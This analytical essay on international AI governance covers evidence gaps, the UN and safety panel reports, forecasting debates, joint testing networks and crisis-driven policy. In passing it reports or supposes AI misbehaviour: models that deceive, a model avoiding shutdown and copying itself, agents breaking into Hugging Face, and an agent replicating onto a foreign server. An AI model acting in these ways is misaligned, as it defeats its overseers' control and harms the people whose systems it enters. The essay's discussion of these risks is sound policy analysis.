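Both panels describe what they call an *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, it may arrive too late to help.

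The two reports show how quickly evidence goes out of date. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that researchers use to test AI. In February 2026 the safety report, which used evidence published before December 2025, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of about 25%. In July the UN panel put the best score at 88%.

Whether to wait for more research depends on what a party already believes. In the earlier example, a disaster would cost each side 1,000, and a rule costing 5 would halve its probability. Suppose a year's research would show for certain whether the disaster was coming. A state that puts the probability at 10% expects a net gain of 45 from acting now. If the rule would work just as well in a year, the state should wait, because it would then bear the rule's cost only if the danger proved real, and its expected gain would rise to 49.5. But if the delay meant the rule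 could remove only 40% of the risk instead of 50%, the expected gain from waiting would be 39.5, and the state should act now.

A company that puts the probability at 0.2% would rather wait in both cases. A company that puts it at 2% would agree that the rule was worth having, since acting now would bring it a net gain of 5. But it would still prefer to wait, because waiting would bring it 7.9 despite the weaker rule. With these numbers, a party prefers to act now only if it puts the probability above roughly 5%. So two parties can agree that a rule is worthwhile and still disagree about whether to adopt it yet.

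A report could help to settle this by changing the parties' estimates or by showing how much harm a delay would do. For loss of control, showing the harm would require a detailed account of how the danger might develop, and Bengio and colleagues list the lack of such threat models among the main gaps in the evidence. The example also optimistically assumes that a year of research would give a clear answer, which Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological weapons did not provide.

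The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists ways to get evidence sooner. Researchers could keep replacing tests that have become too easy, study what happens inside models, and track how systems behave after release, including through incident reports. But much of this evidence belongs to the companies, and the panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A scientific panel can't order a company to open its records. Its report can help ministers learn of discoveries sooner, but the rest of the delay depends on laws, access and money.

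### Is the UN panel independent?

A week after the UN report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised it in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They accept that naming donors is a start. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from technology wealth. But the report doesn't disclose how much each gave or on what conditions, and it contains no declarations of the members' interests. The critics also find it unclear whether governments can filter what the panel publishes. They stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

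They also complain that the panel smoothed over disagreement, although its mandate is to document it. The treatment of loss of control supports this complaint, and so does the general disclaimer, which acknowledges possible objections without identifying who objects or to what.

Their other complaints are less convincing. They object that the panel warns against relying on developers' own tests but then uses benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them. That is fair for some of the data, but several of the panel's main figures come from METR and Epoch AI, research groups outside the companies. They also say the panel covers the harms of existing systems much more thinly than frontier AI and catastrophic risk, yet it devotes long passages to unequal access, neglected languages, jobs, surveillance and children's rights. They are right that the panel doesn't explain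 how it chose and ranked its subjects, which leaves each faction free to suspect that the other's friends set the agenda.

Dignum previously threatened to leave the EU's expert group unless it dropped a warning about long-term risks. She also sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Neither fact weakens the case for disclosure, which would be just as strong if the panel had played down the risk of catastrophe.

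When it released the report, the United Nations (2026) said that the panel's members are independent of any government, company or institution. Members serve in a personal capacity, which means that nobody may instruct them. Readers can't tell from this rule whether a member owns shares in an AI company or works for one, and the list at the front of the report gives each member's country but not their employer. Tucker and colleagues propose published declarations of interests, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a clear account of how the panel decides when its members disagree. Most of these measures would cost little, and the panel could adopt some of them before its full report in 2027.

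Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to how the panel assigns blame, though he approves of a line that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The wording matters to the parties' dispute about causes because two descriptions can both be true but suggest different remedies. "AI models are capable of active deception" directs attention to the model, while "a company released a model that deceives people" directs it to the company.

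### An American refusal

The United States supported the 2025 safety report, which named its Department of Commerce, but not the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. They may have disliked the content, but the government had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. Later in February, its delegate to the New Delhi summit complained of "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), though he was talking about global governance in general, not the report.

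Bengio responded that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The writers controlled the text, so the refusal did not force them to cut anything. Under the climate panel's rules, American officials could have held up the summary until it suited them, but they might also have ended up committed to it. As it is, the US government, which has authority over most of the companies that build frontier models, is not committed to the report's account of the risks.

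### Did anyone change position?

Regulators have used at least the safety report's vocabulary. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion on 23 July 2026 at the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of meetings for policy specialists. Participants noted that California's incident-reporting rules draw partly on the report. They also said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and influence how officials there track harm.

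Common categories make it easier for regulators to compare incidents, but they don't show that regulators rank the dangers alike. The same term may even refer to different risks. In the safety report, "systemic risks" are those that result from widespread use of AI, such as lost jobs. In the EU's AI Act, the term covers large-scale harm from the most capable models, including weapons and loss of control. Two officials could agree that systemic risk is urgent when one is thinking of job losses and the other of biological weapons.

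The New Delhi summit was a better test of whether the reports influence governments. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 edition that it would be showcased there. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised thresholds for dangerous capabilities and if-then commitments in another foreword. But the declaration from the summit, which his government hosted, mentions neither safety nor risk.

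The UN report may have had more influence on how officials describe the problem. Several participants in the July forum thought it had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. That would matter because governments had put capacity-building first in the UN's consultation. But the forum took place only three weeks after the report came out, and participants also described the Geneva discussion as abstract.

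Participants perceived a broader convergence on AI risks across international meetings and attributed it partly to the two reports. Both reports cover disruption to jobs, biological threats, human autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks, and both find gaps in how people measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. The participants' impression is weak evidence that the parties' views have moved closer. Their remarks are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether they came from sceptics who had changed their minds or from people who were already convinced and welcomed the agreement. The participants were also specialists, who are more likely than most officials to have read the reports, and nobody had recorded their views beforehand.

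The agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected panels would be. Bengio led one report and helped to lead the other, two of the safety report's senior advisers sit on the UN panel, and the UN report cites the safety report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. This is close to what Haas calls an epistemic community, and such a network can still be right. A shared list of risks also leaves out the hardest part of a diagnosis, which is deciding which risks are likely and which deserve attention first.

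A better test would be to ask delegates to rank the risks, give the report to a random half of them, and ask everyone to rank the risks again a few months later. Even a small experiment would show more than the impressions of people who already follow the subject.

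## Do debates, joint tests or incidents change minds?

Nobody recorded what officials believed before they read the scientific panels' reports, but researchers studying debate did record participants' beliefs beforehand. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and recorded their estimates before and after the discussions. This was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and search together for evidence that would bring them closer.

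### Two months of argument

Half the participants were sceptics. Nine were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and two were experts in the field. All eleven had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other half were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain that they looked for people who would cooperate and argue well. To recruit the worried group, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

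The participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each met an opponent by video. They had to summarise the opponent's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these. The organisers then turned the most promising into four more precise questions, and participants spent about an hour on each.

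| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Lowest and highest estimates at the end | 0.0001% and 2% | 2.4% and 55% |
| Median chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Median chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
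| Median date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' estimates barely changed. Six of the worried participants lowered theirs, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the debate. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

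The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that less intelligent species have often gone extinct when a more intelligent one arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations.

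*Why They Disagree* (2025) compares what supporters and critics of AI said about extinction, jobs and relationships on a popular podcast, and likewise finds that they disagree mostly about forecasts and causes rather than morals. But podcast guests and forecasters do not have to decide who pays for a rule. The dispute between illustrators and AI companies would probably look more like a conflict of values and interests.

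### How much could one piece of evidence do?

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

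This is less surprising than it looks, because a person's estimate of the danger should already allow for the news they expect. If two people think a warning sign is equally likely to appear, they can't expect that learning whether it appears will, on average, bring their estimates closer. They can expect that only if they disagree about how likely the sign is as well as about the danger.

Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and thinks a warning sign has an 80% chance of appearing. She would move to 24% if it appeared and to 4% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives the sign a 10% chance. He would move to 5.5% if it appeared and to 0.5% if it didn't. The gap between them, now 19 points, would shrink to 18.5 if the sign appeared and to 3.5 if it didn't. In this example, several quiet years would narrow the gap more than an alarming test result would.

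Most of the cruxes were also useful to only one side. The worried group's best questions concerned *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A research programme could therefore answer one side's questions thoroughly without changing the other side's views. Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. If people form these beliefs that way, persuading a few respected sceptics may change more minds than publishing another report.

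The two sides may not need to converge on the risk, though. In the bargaining example with the state and the company, the rule became worthwhile for the company once it put the risk above 1%. One sceptic in the collaboration argued that policy should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Those figures are close to the two groups' median forecasts for that outcome. A negotiator could have won this sceptic's agreement without changing his forecast.

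Results are slightly more encouraging among scientists who have worked with their opponents on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of them said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% found the question too complicated for a yes or no. Many had learned under which conditions each theory held. But these scientists could test their disagreements by running experiments together, which isn't possible for predictions about the year 2100.

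### What the first results showed

Most of the collaboration's cruxes will not have answers until 2030. But 38 of the 172 questions from the earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, now have answers, which give a first indication of who forecasts well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

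The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. The more accurate forecasters also did not share any particular view of the long-term risks. Neither worried experts nor sceptics can therefore use the results yet to show that the other side should defer to them. The 2030 questions may give a clearer answer, although someone could predict AI's abilities correctly and still be wrong about whether people will control it.

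In a newer survey, experts and superforecasters moved closer together without a debate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers 264 of them gave in the summer of 2025 with their answers nine months later. Both groups rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale on which credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap fell by about half. The two groups also gave similar dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

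Events probably caused much of this change, since the survey did not ask the groups to persuade each other. But the groups converged on how much AI would matter, which is different from how dangerous it would be. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

### Opposite forecasts, similar policies

Two widely read publications from April 2025 describe very different futures. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the two.

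The researcher Nicholas Carlini nevertheless persuaded Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors to write down what they agreed on. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025, lists eleven points. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The two sides agree that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that its arrival within a decade would not be normal at all. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, and that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

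Their policy proposals go further than most of the summit declarations. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to protect whistleblowers and employ more technical experts. They also want governments to watch for rapid improvements in AI that a company keeps secret. One side expects such improvements to lead to superintelligence and the other expects real-world obstacles to slow them down, but both think secrecy would be dangerous.

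This is a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement, and it is more specific than the vague texts that Stix and Maas warned about. But none of the six authors had to accept an audit of his own product or spend a ministry's budget. They also left open how far to rely on alignment. *AI 2027* predicts that other methods of control will fail once AI is much more capable than people, while Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in those methods. The two sides could therefore end up arguing over whether a developer that passes its audits may build something more powerful.

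The text grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some of its authors looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. This helps explain why the forecasters' cruxes were so weak. If two theories predict much the same events for the next few years, nobody can use those events to tell which theory is right. The authors are now working on measurements that would distinguish the two futures sooner.

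### Testing the same models

National AI institutes have pursued the more modest goal of agreeing on how to test a model. Their international network has nine countries and the EU as members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The members ran three rounds of joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and summer 2025.

One of these exercises examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third round dealt with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among its subjects.

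Two institutes can test the same model honestly and get different scores. One may try many prompts and add extra tools to find the most the model can do, while the other tests it as an ordinary customer would use it. The first method suits someone worried about determined criminals, and the second suits a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. Differences in settings or scoring can also change the result.

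After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network set out its common ground in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The members agreed that evaluators should say beforehand what a test is for, choose a method that suits that purpose, report how uncertain the result is, and publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. They also agreed that evaluators should test in several languages, because safeguards that work in one may fail in another. In July 2026 the network met again in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers settings, scoring and record-keeping, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

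The members did not agree on whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. Some outside evaluators use a similar "threat model" so that their tests address concrete dangers, but participants noted that many tests just measure performance. None of the three members' papers that AISI describes from the Seoul meeting is mainly about this question. In the closest one, the French institute advises evaluators to first identify the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it.

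The network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Avoiding the question of danger probably makes cooperation easier for the United States. NIST, the agency that houses the American institute, welcomed the network's "preliminary consensus" and promised to keep advocating for American interests there (NIST, 2026).

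People can agree on an AI's test score and still disagree about what it shows. *AI 2027* treats some tests of AI research skills as important evidence that AI will soon automate that research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models will probably get excellent scores, but doubt that the scores show whether AI can do the job. METR (2025), reporting on a survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters that it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, found that researchers were making progress in measuring AI's ability to do AI research, but that people still disagreed considerably about what the measurements implied.

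Shared tests are still useful because a regulator and a company that use the same method can argue about what a result means without also arguing about whether the test was fair. A conditional commitment requires this agreement on the method, plus a threshold that both sides accept before they see the score.

### Scientists who meet unofficially

Chinese and Western scientists have discussed the dangers outside official channels. Since October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and their Chinese colleagues Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have led a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its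 own, or mislead its developers about whether it could do these things. In Venice that September, they urged governments to prepare together for AI emergencies.

These statements are more specific about extreme risks than anything the American and Chinese governments have signed together. They show that scientists can agree on a threat model despite political divisions. But many participants already feared losing control of AI, so the meetings are weak evidence that dialogue persuades sceptics.

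Their influence on governments is also hard to establish. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles the emergency planning that the scientists had asked for. But officials could have copied the idea from the nuclear hotline or adopted it because of the summer's incidents.

### The argument that a crisis will do it

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that the present distribution of power and money makes a binding global agreement nearly impossible. They think a severe AI crisis might change that by making inaction more damaging, shortening the time for decisions and making it harder for any one party to block them. They don't want a crisis, but they want governments to be ready to use one before attention moves elsewhere.

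Wilkinson and colleagues give several precedents for crises leading to international agreement. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments agreed on binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold, and to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates oversight. It helped that central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, and that all the major economies were suffering at once. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most useful for reaching agreement when the institutions and experts are already in place. They also note that poorer countries had little say in the new financial rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

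Their third case, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, is weaker. Within a day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, locking users out of their files. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reformed how it handles such emergencies, but Wilkinson and colleagues concede that there was little international action because no institution had the authority to lead it. They credit the attack with helping to clarify what states may not do in cyberspace, but the United Nations norms they cite date from 2015, two years before the attack.

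The COVID-19 pandemic suggests that a crisis that hurts every country may not be enough to produce a common response, even when an institution exists to deal with it. The World Health Organization had emergency procedures and declared an emergency in January 2020, but governments still responded differently, from Sweden's mostly voluntary measures to China's strict lockdowns. Official counts put the deaths at more than seven million, and estimates of the full toll are several times higher.

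Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no major power currently gains enough from a broad AI treaty. He also argues that governments disagree too much about how important AI is, and that they will change their minds as it advances. Negotiators might agree on a text about deepfakes and jobs, and presidents might then realize that they care more about weapons. The EU's AI Act nearly failed in this way, because it began as technical consumer regulation and became a dispute about economic policy halfway through.

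Leicht therefore expects governments to react to particular problems with narrow deals. His examples are the Washington Naval Treaty, signed in 1922 when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and America had little need for it, and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. He wants policy experts to prepare short proposals that leaders can adopt separately at a "2am top-level crisis meeting", and to brief countries such as Switzerland, India and Qatar, which might have to mediate.

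Wilkinson and colleagues would prepare more: treaty texts with "pre-agreed 'red lines'", emergency powers for AI institutes, tools for shutting models down and private channels between governments. But governments that can't agree on the dangers would struggle to agree on red lines in advance. Leicht's separate proposals avoid some of this difficulty, because a government can adopt one without the others. He accepts that they will be "incompletely theorised" and will not address everyone's worst fear.

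### Did Mythos change American policy?

Events in 2026 offer a partial test. In April, Anthropic said its new model, Mythos Preview, was far better at hacking, and restricted it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but was less sure that it had become much better at finding them. On 8 May, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, METR added Mythos to its own test. The model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, close to what forecasters had expected for the end of the year.

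The American government acted soon afterwards. Its AI centre announced new testing agreements with companies in May, and the executive order asking for voluntary early access to models followed in June.

The timing of the order and the choice of the Treasury and two security agencies to run the scheme both suggest that Mythos influenced it, since banks and security services have reason to worry about a model that hacks well. But the White House had already warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks in July 2025, and its centre had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before the May announcement, so the government could have reached the same policy without Mythos. It is reasonable to suspect that Mythos hastened a policy that was already developing, but this is conjecture. Drafts of the order from before April, or testimony from the officials who wrote it, would be much better evidence than the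 sequence of events.

Even if Mythos did prompt the order, it would support only part of the crisis argument. Mythos was a warning rather than a disaster, so it would show that a demonstration can lead a government to act before anybody gets hurt. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had said that demonstrations would change their minds. But the resulting scheme was national and voluntary, while Wilkinson and colleagues hope for binding international rules.

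The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July was closer to a crisis. By the end of September, the UN Security Council had met on the risks of the most capable models, and the United States and China had agreed to set up their incident channel. These steps fit Leicht's prediction of narrow deals made by political leaders much better than they fit the hope for binding rules. President Trump told the General Assembly that same month that he rejected international control of AI.

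### When a crisis divides the parties

An incident can also leave people further apart by making each side more confident in its own view. At the Security Council, Clément Delangue, whose company the agents had hacked, still worried most about concentrated power, while Dario Amodei worried most about misuse and loss of control. After such an attack, someone who shares Delangue's view may want to give more people access to strong models so that they can defend themselves, while someone who shares Amodei's may want to restrict access.

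Blame makes this worse. The financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, but an AI-driven attack might hurt only one, which could then suspect its rival of sabotage. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves observe that governments increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence, and an emergency would not end that disagreement. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, since angry leaders ignored expert advice and imposed terms on Germany that contributed to later disaster.

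Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing before an incident who will investigate it and what records companies must keep. Borrowing a method from the adversarial collaboration, officials from each country could also privately write down what they would conclude from several hypothetical incidents, such as an agent copying itself onto a foreign server, and what evidence would convince them that each was an accident. They could then compare answers while nobody was angry to find out which incidents they would interpret differently.
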